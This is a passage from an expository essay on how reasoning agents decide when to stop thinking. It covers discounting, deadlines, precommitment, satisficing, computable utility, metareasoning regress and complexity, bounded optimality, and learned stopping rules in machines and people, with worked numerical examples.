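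The other way allows an unlimited number of versions, each trusting the next, but only about claims that some checkable condition holds at every moment, such as "the AI has not destroyed the world by time t". The claim that somebody will eventually press the button doesn't have this form, because it can't be proved false at any particular moment. The restriction therefore blocks the argument for waiting.

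Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox reappeared in almost the same form in a system that used probabilities instead of proofs.

### Discounting and deadlines

Discounting gives the agent a reason to stop. If each step reduces the value of every later payoff by one part in a thousand, an agent working on S, which may be impossible to settle, gives up after 86 failures. At one part in ten thousand, it gives up after 208.

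Discounting works for Pollock's wine if the wine's quality approaches a ceiling, because any fixed discount rate will eventually outweigh the remaining improvement. But if the wine's value grows by 5 per cent a year and the drinker discounts by only 3 per cent, waiting looks better every year. Discounting also has to reflect what the agent wants. Someone who cares equally about people living now and people living in ten thousand years can't adopt a discount rate just to make the calculation end.

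A steady risk of losing everything has a similar effect. Suppose a company's value rises by the same amount each year while it faces a constant risk of collapse. The owner has more to lose as time goes on, so should eventually sell. If the annual risk is 1 per cent, the owner should sell after a century, when an extra year adds 1 per cent to the company's value, about what the risk takes away. The forum post *An optimal stopping paradox* considers this case but wrongly concludes that the owner will wait forever, because it treats the owner's problem as the same at every moment.

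A known deadline also removes the paradox. If the offer closes after 1,000 steps, the agent should use all of them and then take B, for an expected payoff just under 0.7. The argument for postponing forever fails because the agent knows it will have no later chance to act. Real agents always have some last moment, if only because machines wear out and computing power is finite. But the agent must know when the deadline is. If it knows only that it will stop working some day, it may still be computing when that day arrives.

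### Binding oneself to a date

If nothing outside forces a decision, the agent could commit itself in advance. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) examines this with a puzzle called Satan's apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that the offers end after a finite time. She likes apple, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she will have to leave the Garden of Eden. Whatever she does about the others, taking any particular piece gives her a little more apple and makes no difference to whether she has to leave. If she reasons like this about every piece, she takes them all and has to leave.

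If Eve could choose the whole set of pieces at once, she wouldn't have to take them all, even though each piece is worth taking. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that in infinite cases, rationality doesn't require an agent to choose the best option for each part of a decision. Eve still has no best set to pick. When the possible payoffs have a ceiling, Arntzenius and colleagues suggest picking a very large number, since that gets very close to the ceiling. An agent working on S might settle on 500 steps and end up less than 0.00001 short of 0.7.

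When the choices come one by one, a plan to stop doesn't help unless Eve can make it irrevocable. If she resolves to take a million pieces and no more, she will find after the millionth that the next one is still worth having. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that if she can't bind herself to the plan, and is sure that her current choice won't affect her later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece. In their view she is rational but unlucky to lack the power to bind herself.

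Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence of standard decision theory. He gives the pieces values of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and sets the loss of the Garden at 10, so Eve ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused everything. She can foresee this, but the theory still requires her to take each piece. The defence assumes that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it happens only to agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham thinks this assumption should be rejected, and shows that it would also affect other disputes, including whether agents who take only one box in Newcomb's problem have the better theory because they end up richer.

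In the bet on S, an agent only has to stop once, so even an unreliable tendency to stop is enough. Suppose that before each free step, the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking B by accident. It will then almost certainly act at some point, and its expected payoff is about 0.695. An agent that never makes this mistake gets 0.4. Eve, by contrast, has to refuse infinitely many times. As Arntzenius and colleagues note, if she had even a tiny independent chance of giving in at each offer, she would be virtually certain to take infinitely many pieces.

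### Accepting a good enough option

Satisficing also gives the agent a stopping point. When no option is best, Meacham allows an agent to choose any option within some tiny margin of the highest attainable value. If there is no upper limit, he requires only that the option be worth more than some very large amount.

In the bet on S, this rule works without any binding. After n failures, unlimited further thought could add at most 0.2q to the 0.6 from B. By the 605th failure, this possible gain is below one millionth. An agent with a margin of one millionth can then take B, and it will make the same choice if it reconsiders later, because q only falls. The rule does not work this way for Eve if her pieces are all the same size, because the next piece is always worth as much as the last.

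But the rule has to be slightly stronger than Meacham's. Taking one more free step also comes within the margin, so a rule that only permits the agent to stop also permits it to continue every time. To ensure that the agent acts, the rule has to require it to stop as soon as stopping is good enough. The choice of margin hardly affects the payoff in this case.

### Acting before the thinking is finished

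All these remedies assume that the agent has to finish thinking before it acts. Often it doesn't. Suppose the agent can take B immediately and exchange it for A later without charge. It should take B at once and continue working on S. There is a 1 in 4 chance that it will eventually find a proof, and swapping to A then gains 0.4, so its expected payoff is

0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7.

No plan to think first and act later reaches this figure. Endless thinking is now harmless, because an agent that never settles S still has 0.6. For example, if a switch should be up when S is true and down when S is false, the agent can put it in the position more likely to be right today and move it if a proof later shows that position is wrong.

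If exchanging B for A carries a fee of 0.1, taking B immediately is worth 0.675. Waiting before taking B can still be better, because the agent avoids the fee if it finds a proof first, so the earlier paradox remains on a smaller scale. But an agent that takes B immediately gives up at most 0.025, a small loss in exchange for not having to work out when to stop.

Reversible action removes the harm done by delay, but computing still uses resources. With c at 0.001 and no penalty for exchanging, the agent should still abandon S after 55 failures, because the value of another step is unchanged.

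Pollock came to think that most planning has to consist of adopting good plans of limited scope and revising them as better ones come along. *Against Optimality* gives the example of an office robot that has to deliver a document to either of two offices. Delivering it to the first is better. But delivering it to the second and then recharging the battery is better still, and delivering it to the first and then recharging is better than that. One can nearly always improve a plan by adding something useful to it, so a search for the best plan has no natural end. A robot also can't redo all its planning whenever it learns something. A planetary rover that discovers that sand of a certain colour is loose has to change its route without planning everything again.

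A participant in the forum exchange *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?* similarly suggests that updateless agents could start acting early and perhaps converge on the ideal policy over time.

This approach works only to the extent that the agent can undo its actions. A chess program can't take back a move, and a patient put on a ventilator needlessly may be hard to wean off it. Waiting can also be irreversible, so it isn't always the cautious choice.

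### Whether utility has to be computable

One response to the zero-price paradox is that no sensible agent could have such preferences. Many decision theorists assume that an agent's utility is a computable function of the world. This means that a program could read a complete description of the world, perhaps an infinitely long one, and print the utility to any desired accuracy after a finite time.

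*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) explains why this assumption is stronger than it looks. A program that stops has read only a finite part of the description, so the rest can change the answer only slightly. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. One can write its history as a string of digits, with 0 for each day it waits and 1 for the day it presses. A program can look for the 1 and print 10 when it finds it. If the string is all zeros, the program searches forever. It can't print −10 after a trillion zeros, because the next digit might be a 1.

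Doubt about S isn't a problem of this type, because one of two very short programs gives the correct value of A. The zero-price bet is uncomputable because of the payoff for never acting. Taking B is worth 0.6 however late the agent does it, but waiting forever is worth 0, and no finite part of the agent's history distinguishes a very long wait from an endless one. Discounting removes this jump, since the value of taking B then shrinks towards 0 as the delay grows. When utilities have no such jump and the agent has a finite number of options and observations at each step, a best policy always exists.

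A defender of computable utility can therefore say that the requirement removes the paradox. Demski thinks that it may also rule out legitimate preferences, and that an agent doesn't need to assign utilities to complete worlds. In Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's approach, the agent assigns values directly to events it can think about and keeps those values consistent as it learns more.

For example, an agent might assign a probability of 0.5 to pressing the button today, 0.4 to pressing it later and 0.1 to never pressing it. Its expected utility is then 8. If today passes without a press, the last two probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, and its expected utility drops to 6. The agent can make these calculations without a program that evaluates an infinite history. Pressing the button now guarantees a utility of 10, so the agent would do that.

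A reviewer of the essay doubts that this helps as much as Demski suggests. Suppose someone picks a program at random and presses the button if and when the program halts. An agent can calculate the probability of any finite stretch of this history, but no program can calculate the probability that the button ever gets pressed, so the value of that event is as uncomputable as the value of the world. The reviewer also sees little reason to want uncomputable preferences when researchers don't yet fully understand agents with computable ones.

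I find it hard to dismissing such preferences entirely, since people readily say that they want something never to happen.

Requiring goals to be computable amounts to saying that events far enough in the future hardly matter. That is a claim about values, and a fact about programs can't establish it.

Demski's alternative doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. He would have the agent form its expectations by logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved statements that no efficient betting strategy can exploit indefinitely. Such an agent presses the button in the simple case, because any doubt about its future conduct makes pressing now the better choice. But Demski concedes that when each delay brings a benefit, the agent could put off acting forever. Logical induction doesn't ensure that the agent will come to predict correctly whether it will ever stop, and its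 belief that it will stop later is consistent at every moment. In the zero-price bet, for example, the agent could go on expecting almost 0.7 from a policy worth 0.4. Demski regards this as a problem for the system's builders, who would need some way to correct the mistake.

### Certifying that reflection can stop

In *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, Ben West (2026) proposes a way for an agent to tell when further thought is unlikely to change its mind. The paper is about people who want to do good and worry that they have overlooked something decisive. For example, someone may know that people who give up beef eat more of other animals, and that smaller animals spend more days on factory farms per calorie, but not have connected the two facts. Once they do, a campaign against beef may look harmful. West is responding to DiGiovanni, who thinks that past reversals like this suggest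 there will be more, and that one should often suspend judgment.

West treats the missing step as a computation that the person hasn't done yet. Let v be the current estimate of how much better one action is than another, and let R be the expected total of the squared changes that further reflection would make to v. If the agent can't predict the direction of those changes, which is Skyrms's condition for trustworthy thinking, then a standard inequality limits the chance that unlimited reflection would reverse the choice:

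P(reversal) ≤ R / (R + v²).

If v is 0.1 and the square root of R is 0.01, the chance is at most about 1 per cent. The agent can therefore pick a tolerance and stop computing when this upper bound falls below it.

In the bet where S may be unsettleable, B is ahead of A by 0.1, and R is 0.25q. The limit on the chance of a reversal starts at 93 per cent, although the true chance is only 25 per cent. The limit falls below 5 per cent after 305 failures, and the true chance after 109. The certificate is therefore valid but very cautious. It also leaves out the penalty for thinking. With that penalty, c, at 0.001, the agent should stop after 55 failures, when the chance of a reversal is still about 12 per cent. The method is more useful when thinking carries no penalty, because it gives the agent a definite point at which its choice is good enough.

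Estimating R is the difficult part. West assumes that people tend to think of the most important considerations first, so the remaining changes are probably smaller than those already seen. For instance, people choosing between two research projects will consider how useful the results would be long before they ask which project a friend would find cooler. This assumption is plausible for many practical decisions but not for a proof search, where hundreds of steps may change nothing before the next one settles the question. R shrinks in the bet on S only because the example stipulates how likely it is that S can be settled and how quickly a search would settle it.

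West's main evidence that the approach can work is the chess engine Stockfish, which searches for longer when its chosen move keeps changing. In one example, the engine switches moves on its 16th round of search, switches back on the 18th, and plays the move once its choice has held steady to the 20th. A commenter, Pedro Afonso, objects that such rules work in chess because engines have been tuned on huge numbers of games, and can fail badly in unfamiliar positions. West replies that the inequality holds for any distribution, but accepts that the estimate of R doesn't. Chess is also a favourable case because enough computation is sure to settle any position. A steady choice after 20 rounds is weaker evidence when the agent doesn't know whether its search could ever find the answer.

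## The cost of deciding how long to think

Deciding whether a computation is worth doing is itself a computation, and it uses time and computing power that the agent could otherwise use to work on S. So far, the agent has applied its stopping rules as if this decision used neither.

In the bet where S may be unsettleable and each step costs 0.001, an agent that gives up after 55 failures gets 0.623 on average. If it also recalculates the value of the next step every time, at a cost of 0.0005 per recalculation, and still gives up after 55 failures, its average falls to about 0.600. It would have got the same by taking B at the start, so the recalculations cancel the whole benefit of thinking.

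### The regress

The agent could check only when checking is worthwhile, but then it has to work out when that is. Suppose S can certainly be settled, and the agent thinks the chance of settling it at each step is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.004 throughout. It could start searching and treat each failure as evidence for the lower figure. The best such plan gives up after 267 failures and gains 0.03 on average over taking B. If the agent knew the figure, it would search until S was settled at 0.01 and take B immediately at 0.004, for an average gain of 0.05. Finding out the figure before searching is therefore worth 0.02.

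Whether the agent should work out how long to think depends on how much computation that would take, which it may not know either. It could investigate this too, but that would take more computation. Every decision about whether to think raises another of the same kind, without end.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, treats this regress mathematically. In Lipman's example, an agent can take $100 or an amount set by a formula, such as nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can see the formula but doesn't know the amount, much as it doesn't know the value of A in the bet on S. It could test the number on a computer. If it isn't sure the computer can do this, it could buy a book of algorithms or learn a new programming language, but it may be unsure about those options too.

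Lipman builds the agent's options in levels. Level 0 contains the actions, level 1 adds every procedure for reducing the agent's uncertainty about the actions, level 2 adds every procedure for reducing its uncertainty about the level 1 procedures, and so on. The aim is to reach a fixed point, where another level would add nothing because the set of options already includes every way of investigating its own members.

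Going through all the finite levels usually isn't enough. For example, no finite level contains a procedure that does one calculation new to level 1, then one new to level 2, and so on, because it always moves on to a higher level. Lipman therefore extends the sequence with transfinite ordinals, which continue the counting after all the whole numbers. The main theorem is that a long enough sequence always reaches a fixed point, provided there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty one calculation can draw on.

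The fixed point answers the objection that theories of costly thinking contradict themselves by assuming that an agent too limited to choose the best action can still choose the best way of thinking. At the fixed point, the set contains every option the agent has, so one can consistently assume that the agent picks the option that looks best to it. Only the theorist has to work through the levels, to describe the agent's choice correctly.

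The theorem is much less help to an agent deciding how long to work on S. It proves that the fixed point exists without showing how to construct it. It also takes as given the agent's impressions of each option before any thinking, which may be badly wrong. If a search for a proof looks hopeless, taking B immediately counts as optimal in Lipman's sense, even if the search would gain 0.1. And no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that procedure itself.

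Philosophers still argue about the regress. Mongin uses it in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* to question whether optimising is always rational. Thorstad (2022) treats it as an open problem in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* and offers a solution.

### How hard the metalevel decision is

Even without a regress, the metalevel decision can be too hard to solve exactly. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) analyse three problems that arise in some form in most systems that control their own thinking.

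Suppose a newspaper company has five hours overnight to improve its delivery truck routes in three cities by computer, and knows exactly how much any amount of computing would save in each city. It can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should spend all six on the third city and save 4. One extra hour changes the entire schedule, so the company can't find the best plan by extending a shorter one. The general problem of dividing computing time among tasks is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. It becomes easy if each hour of computing always saves less than the hour before, but many algorithms don't meet this condition because they need a set-up period before they save anything.

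The other two problems involve uncertainty about what the thinking will reveal. Suppose a robot can dig at one of three sites, for gold, silver or copper, and has time to test only two of them. It should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold, since finding copper, which is worth less, wouldn't change its choice. If it finds no silver, it should test for copper, which is much more likely to be there than gold. Finding just the best first test is NP-hard, even when each option allows only one test with two possible results.

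The hardest problem is identifying the situation one is in. A robot reaches a gap in the floor that could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon, and a wrong guess will destroy it. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is indoors, but if it has time for two, it should first drop something into the gap and listen for it to land. Choosing the best sequence of tests in such cases is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

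These are worst-case results, and Conitzer and Sandholm don't intend them as an argument against metareasoning. The results also assume a fixed limit on thinking, whereas the agent in the bet pays for each step. The bet on S has a simple exact solution, but an agent that faces many kinds of decisions can't count on finding one each time.

For planning a series of moves, the theory looks more encouraging. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015) consider agents such as a Mars rover facing a sandstorm. At each moment, the rover either makes the move given by its current plan or thinks for another cycle while the storm gets closer. The right choice depends on the state of the world and on how far the planning program has got, so Lin and colleagues combine the two into one larger Markov decision process. They prove that solving this larger problem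 is at most polynomially harder than the planning itself. If the planning takes n steps, the larger problem takes at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

That can still be far too much computation. If the power is 2, a million steps of planning become a trillion steps of deciding when to plan. The agent then has to decide how much time to give to that decision, which brings back the regress. The method in the proof also runs the planner until it finishes and records every state it passes through. By then the agent has the complete plan and no longer needs to know when to stop planning. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows in advance what the planner will do at each step. Otherwise the agent would have to learn this by trial and error, which takes even more computation.

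### An approximate method

Lin and colleagues estimate the value of thinking from the planner's recent progress. Their planner keeps an upper limit on the expected cost of each action, lowers these limits as it works, and recommends the action with the lowest limit. The method assumes that the next cycle will lower each limit by no more than the last cycle did, and that each drop will be the same fraction of the previous one for every action.

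Suppose action 1 has a limit of 10, which last fell by 1, and action 2 has a limit of 11, which last fell by 4. Action 2's limit will fall below action 1's if the next drops are more than a third as large as the last ones. If every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the probability of this is 2/3, and the expected saving from being able to switch is 0.67. The agent should think for another cycle if the cycle costs less than 0.67. The rule is myopic but quick, since the work grows only in proportion to the number of actions.

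Tests of the method used simulated worlds, each a 100-by-100 grid with winds that help or hinder the agent on its way to a goal. The agent started with a crude plan that it could improve by thinking. The table compares the expected cost of following the crude plan with that of following the best possible plan, excluding the cost of thinking.

| Test world | Crude plan | Best plan | Result of the method |
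|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stays put while thinking; cost of thinking varies | 1,089 | 104 | Better than every simpler rule |
| Agent stays put while thinking; cost of moving varies | 767 | 68 | Better than every simpler rule |
| Thinking and moving are very expensive at the start | 979 | 114 | Good: the agent left quickly and did its thinking elsewhere |
| Wind moves the agent while it thinks, mostly away from the goal | 251 | 66 | Little gain |
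| Same, with a helpful wind along the top edge | 119 | 66 | Much better than without the helpful wind |

The simpler rules included planning for a fixed number of cycles and then acting. In the first two worlds, the method beat them even when they used the best settings for each case. But where the wind blew the agent off course, thinking for one to three cycles and then leaving was close to optimal. The method did well in many runs there, but occasionally the agent thought for too long and the wind carried it to an unfamiliar square. The agent had no record of the planner's progress for that square, so it had to think again, and the wind carried it further away.

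### Dividing time between planning and working

Some thinking about thinking makes the rest go faster. A mathematician might spend a morning choosing a line of attack before trying to prove S. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, calculate how much time this kind of planning deserves. They divide the total time into three parts:

t = tₑ + tₘ + tₘₘ,

where tₑ is the time spent solving the problem, tₘ is the time spent planning how to solve it, and tₘₘ is the time spent working out the best division between the two.

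In one of Horvitz and Breese's models, an answer is worth 1 − e^(−k tₑ) after tₑ seconds of work, where k measures how fast the agent makes progress. If the agent can't plan and each second of delay reduces the value by c, it should work for ln(k/c)/k seconds. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, this is 9.16 seconds, leaving a value of 0.23 after subtracting the loss from delay. If c doubles, the agent should work for only 2.23 seconds, leaving 0.02. Horvitz and Breese include a hundredth of a second for using the formula.

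Planning increases k. Suppose k starts at k₀ and rises by l for each second of planning. If the agent has T seconds in total to divide between planning and working, and delay has no other cost, the model implies that it should plan for

tₘ = (T − k₀/l)/2

seconds, or not at all if this is negative. With k₀ = 0.1 and l = 0.02, an agent that has 5 seconds or less should start work immediately. An agent that has 20 seconds should plan for 7.5 of them, which raises the value of its answer from 0.86 to 0.96. With very large budgets, planning should take up almost half the time.

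Horvitz and Breese end the regress at the third level by using a formula that takes a small, fixed amount of computation. But using it requires knowing k₀ and l. One can measure them for a type of calculation a system does every day, but hardly for a search for the first proof of S.

Breese and Horvitz (1990, posted online in 2013) tried the approach in *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks*, on networks of probabilities like the ones Protos used. Rearranging such a network into clusters can speed up the calculation, but finding a good arrangement takes time. Every half second, their program used statistics from earlier networks to decide whether to look for a better arrangement. Compared with a fixed rule of using the first arrangement found, the program often did better when delay greatly reduced the answer's value, did marginally worse when the value declined slowly, and did equally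 well when there was a deadline. The first arrangement was usually very good, so there was little to gain from looking further.

The size of the budget also matters for current AI agents. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a controller reviews the work so far, proposes next steps, judges which is worth the budget it would use and assigns it to "workers". Language model calls by the controller and the workers count against the same budget. On ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding whole programs, the system scored 71.5 per cent using OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compared with 63.7 per cent for a version that made each control decision in a single call and 58.0 per cent for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. With Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the system's lead over Anthropic's Claude Code was much smaller, at 67.2 to 65.5 per cent.

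These runs had a budget of 1,200 calls. With small budgets, the controller's overhead could make the results worse, as the model of planning time would predict. The controller judges the value of each step in words and doesn't calculate the value of computation (VOC), so the experiment supports spending effort on control but doesn't test the VOC formula.

### Judging the program instead of the decision

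Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by changing what they optimise. They argue that finding the ideal sequence of computations for each decision is often harder than the decision itself, so a standard that requires it is one that no program can meet. Their alternative, bounded optimality, applies to the agent's program as a whole. The best program for a machine M in a set of environments E is

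l_opt = the program l, among all those M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E),

where V is the expected utility of everything that happens when M runs the program, including the effects of any delay.

A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of them don't play chess, but at least one must have the best expected results under tournament conditions. A real machine can therefore always meet the standard, even if nobody knows which program to run.

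This removes the regress because the time a program spends deciding whether to think already counts against it, like any other time it uses. In the bet where S may be unsettleable, a program that counts to 55 failures and then takes B does better than one that recalculates before every step. The counting program doesn't need to reason about the value of computation because someone did that reasoning beforehand.

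Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with a simulated machine that sorts mail. It reads the postcode on each letter with a neural network and sends the letter to a bin. When the next letter arrives, the machine must immediately sort the current one using the best answer it has, or put it in the reject bin if it has none. Slower networks are more accurate. One that takes 1 second is right 59 per cent of the time, and one that takes 2 seconds is right 83 per cent.

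If the next letter's arrival time were known, the best program would run the most accurate network that finishes in time. If letters arrive at random, the machine can do better by running a fast network first, in case the next letter comes early, and then a slower one. Russell and Subramanian give an algorithm that finds the best sequence, and applied it to 40 networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. The machine performed best at 6 letters a minute, where the best sequence did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware. In a separate test with a fixed average arrival time, the advantage grew as the timing became less predictable.

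The designer doesn't need to know in advance how accurate each network is. Russell and Subramanian show that if a learning process finds rules within ε of the best of their kind, and estimates their quality to within δ, the resulting program falls short of the best one by at most ε + 2δ. If ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.04. The guarantee holds with high probability if future letters resemble the ones used for training.

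### A less demanding standard

Finding the single best program is hopeless for most tasks, so Russell and Subramanian define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if there is some number k such that, on a machine k times as fast, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. This must hold for the worst case at every level of complexity above some minimum. Such a program needs only faster hardware, not a different design, to match the best, though this means little if k is enormous.

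With this definition, one program can handle deadlines that its designer didn't foresee. It runs a program suited to a deadline of 1 second, then ones suited to 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and keeps the best answer. If the deadline turns out to be 5 seconds, it has to complete the 8-second run to be sure of matching a program designed for 5 seconds. The runs up to and including that one take 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, but a machine four times as fast completes them in 3.75. The same factor of 4 is enough for any deadline, if each component program is the best one for its own deadline.

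But this program needs a way to determine when to stop. In the mail sorter, it stops when the next letter arrives. When each second of computing lowers the value of the result and nothing interrupts the program, Russell and Subramanian give it a target quality at which it should stop, and the right target depends on how quickly the value falls. They don't analyse deadlines that arrive without warning. An agent working on S usually has no signal like the next letter's arrival, so it must still choose a stopping rule even if it doubles the length of each run.

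### The designer's problem

Under bounded optimality, the designer still has to search through an enormous number of programs and decide when to stop searching, so one can object that it only moves the problem. But the designer does this work once, and the program may run a million times. In the bet, counting to 55 saves about 0.022 each time compared with recalculating before every step. If working out the number 55 uses up 1 unit, the savings make up for it after about 45 bets. A designer can also use a learning process or accept a program that is close to the best.

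This reply works well for mail sorting but is weaker for unusual problems. Russell and Subramanian note that for one decision in one situation, bounded optimality coincides with the older standard of choosing the best deliberation. An agent that faces S only once can't spread the work of design over many bets. It has to use a rule from other problems, which may not be similar enough. The designer also has to specify how likely the various environments are, so mistaken impressions can still do harm, as in Lipman's model.

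### Errors in both directions

An agent with a goal that needs unbounded thought will therefore have to use a rule that takes little computation, and that rule can make it stop too early or too late. Lin and colleagues' rule could undervalue thinking because it was myopic. Another version overvalued thinking because it assumed that the limits for different actions fell independently, which exaggerated the chance that one action would overtake another. Looking further ahead made performance worse because prediction errors built up.

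Which error is more harmful depends on the price of computation. In the bet where S may be unsettleable, these are the losses from giving up after half or twice the ideal number of failures:

| Price of a step | Ideal number of failures | Loss from half as many | Loss from twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| 0.00001 | 297 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

An agent that isn't sure of its stopping rule should lean towards stopping early when each step takes a lot of time or computation, and towards continuing when each step takes little.

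A stopping rule probably stops too early if lowering the penalty for computation hardly changes how long the agent thinks, or if the agent often switches to a better choice when given extra time. It probably stops too late if the agent regularly expects more improvement than it gets, or if most results are good but a few long runs are disastrous.

Stopping too late is easier to notice than stopping too early. The agent can count the steps it wasted, but if it gives up on S after 55 failures, it never learns whether step 56 would have produced a proof. To find out, it has to continue some searches past its stopping point. If it ran one search in twenty for up to 55 extra steps, this would cost less than 0.003 per bet on average. Any proofs it found in those steps would show how much it had been missing. But if it found none, it still couldn't tell whether its questions could never be settled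 or just needed much longer searches.

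## How people and language models learn when to stop

An agent that faces many similar decisions can learn from experience when to stop. Lan, Tsai and colleagues' Go program, for example, learned to predict when more search wouldn't change its move. Learning takes time, but the agent does it beforehand and can then apply the result quickly to each new question. The main obstacle is that an agent can't practise in every possible state of belief, so it needs a stopping rule with only a few numbers to learn.

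Frederick Callaway, Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and two colleagues give such a rule in *Learning to select computations*. Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search (BMPS), relies on the benefit of computing, before subtracting the time and other resources it uses, lying between two quantities that are easier to calculate. The benefit is at least the myopic value, which is the value of computing for one step and then acting, because the agent can always stop there. It is at most the value of perfect information, because thinking can't help the agent more than knowing the truth would.

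In one test problem, an agent predicts which of two outcomes will occur, such as whether a share price will rise or fall. It gains 1 point if it is right and loses 1 point if it is wrong. Before predicting, it can run simulations, each of which produces one of the two outcomes with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know. If it initially considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, its expected score is 0 with no simulations, 0.33 after one, and 0.5 if it knows the probability exactly. The benefit of computing is therefore between 0.33 and 0.5.

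After that first simulation, the myopic value of a second is zero. If the second agrees with the first, the agent keeps its prediction, and if it disagrees, the tie makes both predictions equally good. The myopic rule therefore stops after one simulation, however little computation the next would take. But if two more simulations both disagreed with the first, the agent would change its prediction, and running both would raise the expected payoff to 0.40. The value of perfect information is still 0.17, so an agent that takes it into account has a reason to continue.

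BMPS combines these quantities in a weighted sum:

VOC ≈ w₁ × myopic value + w₂ × value of perfect information + w₃ × value of perfect information about the relevant unknowns − w₄ × c.

The third term covers only the unknowns relevant to the computation, which matters when there are many unknowns. The first three weights add up to 1, and w₄ is at least 1 because the agent may go on to take more steps. The agent does the computation with the highest estimate and stops when no estimate is above zero. To set the weights, a program tries different values on thousands of simulated decisions and keeps those with the best average result after subtracting the penalty for computing.

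The right weights depend on c, the penalty for each step of computation. In the prediction problem, when c was 0.001, the formula that best matched the true value of computation was 0.76 times the value of perfect information, plus 0.46 times the myopic value, minus 4.5c. When c was 0.1, it was the myopic value minus c. When the penalty is high, the next step will probably be the last, as the myopic rule assumes.

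The learned rule came within about 5 per cent of the best possible result on the prediction problem at every penalty for computing. When more than one simulation was worthwhile, it did 20 per cent better on average than the myopic rule. Callaway, Lieder, Griffiths and their colleagues also tested it on choosing among two to five actions with unknown chances of success, and on planning a route of two to six moves. The scores below are average rewards minus the penalty for computing, and the planning scores are per move.

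| Problem | BMPS | Blinkered rule | Myopic rule | Computing as much as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among actions | 0.654 | 0.656 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Planning a route | 0.392 | 0.368 | 0.307 | −1.740 |

The best possible score for choosing among actions was 0.660. For planning, the optimum could be calculated only for routes of two or three moves, where BMPS reached 98 per cent of it. A deep neural network that learned the choice problem without the formula scored only 0.58, despite training on more than five times as many decisions.

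These scores leave out the time it takes to apply the rule. To test whether the rule is worth that time, they simulated an emergency manager who has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city costs 1 and failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits costs 20, so the manager should evacuate when the chance of serious damage is above 5 per cent. The manager has one supercomputer, and each simulation of one city takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours.

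The learned rule took a few milliseconds to choose each simulation. It did better than dividing the simulations evenly between the cities, regardless of simulation length, and its advantage was greater with 30 cities than with 10. These times don't include training, so the method is most useful for decisions that come up often and involve long computations.

### How people choose a way of thinking

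People also have to decide how long to think, and they rarely have time to fully weigh the benefits of more thought against the time and effort it takes. For many tasks, from mental arithmetic to choosing an investment, they know several methods, some quick and others more accurate. Their choice of method largely determines how long they think.

Lieder and Griffiths, in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, propose that people learn to predict how well each method will work from easily noticed features of the problem. The value of using strategy s is then

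VOC(s) = expected payoff − γ × expected time,

where γ is what the person could otherwise earn per unit of time. In the model, people estimate γ from their earnings so far, and predict the payoff and the time from weighted sums of the features. They adjust the weights after each attempt. They also sometimes try a method they are unsure about, because always using the current favourite could keep them from discovering a better one. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that a simple network in the brain could make these predictions in a fraction of a second, which would avoid the regress of thinking about how to think.

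They tested the model by asking people to sort lists of numbers. Cocktail sort, which goes back and forth along the list swapping neighbours that are out of order, is quick if the list is short or nearly sorted. Merge sort, which combines short sorted lists into longer ones, is better for long lists in nearly reverse order. In two pilot studies, 200 people followed one method or the other step by step, which showed how long each comparison and move took. At those speeds, a fully reversed list of 64 numbers takes roughly 17 minutes with cocktail sort and 7 with merge sort. If the list is nearly sorted, cocktail sort takes about a minute.

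In the main experiment, 100 participants practised both methods on 11 lists of at most 32 numbers. They then chose a method for each of 18 new lists, knowing they would have to carry out one of their choices. They picked merge sort for 82 per cent of the long, nearly reversed lists, where it was faster. For nearly sorted lists, where it was slower, they picked it for only 30 per cent of the long ones and 27 per cent of the short ones. Of all participants, 83 per cent chose merge sort more often when it was the better method than when it was not.

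Cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists, so anyone who had learned only which method works best on average would have kept using it. Two earlier theories assume that people learn this way, and neither could reproduce the result. Another theory, which links methods to types of problem, reproduced it only when Lieder and Griffiths gave it categories tailored to the experiment. It then predicted that 59 per cent of people would adapt their choices. Lieder and Griffiths's own model predicted 70.5 per cent, and the actual share was higher.

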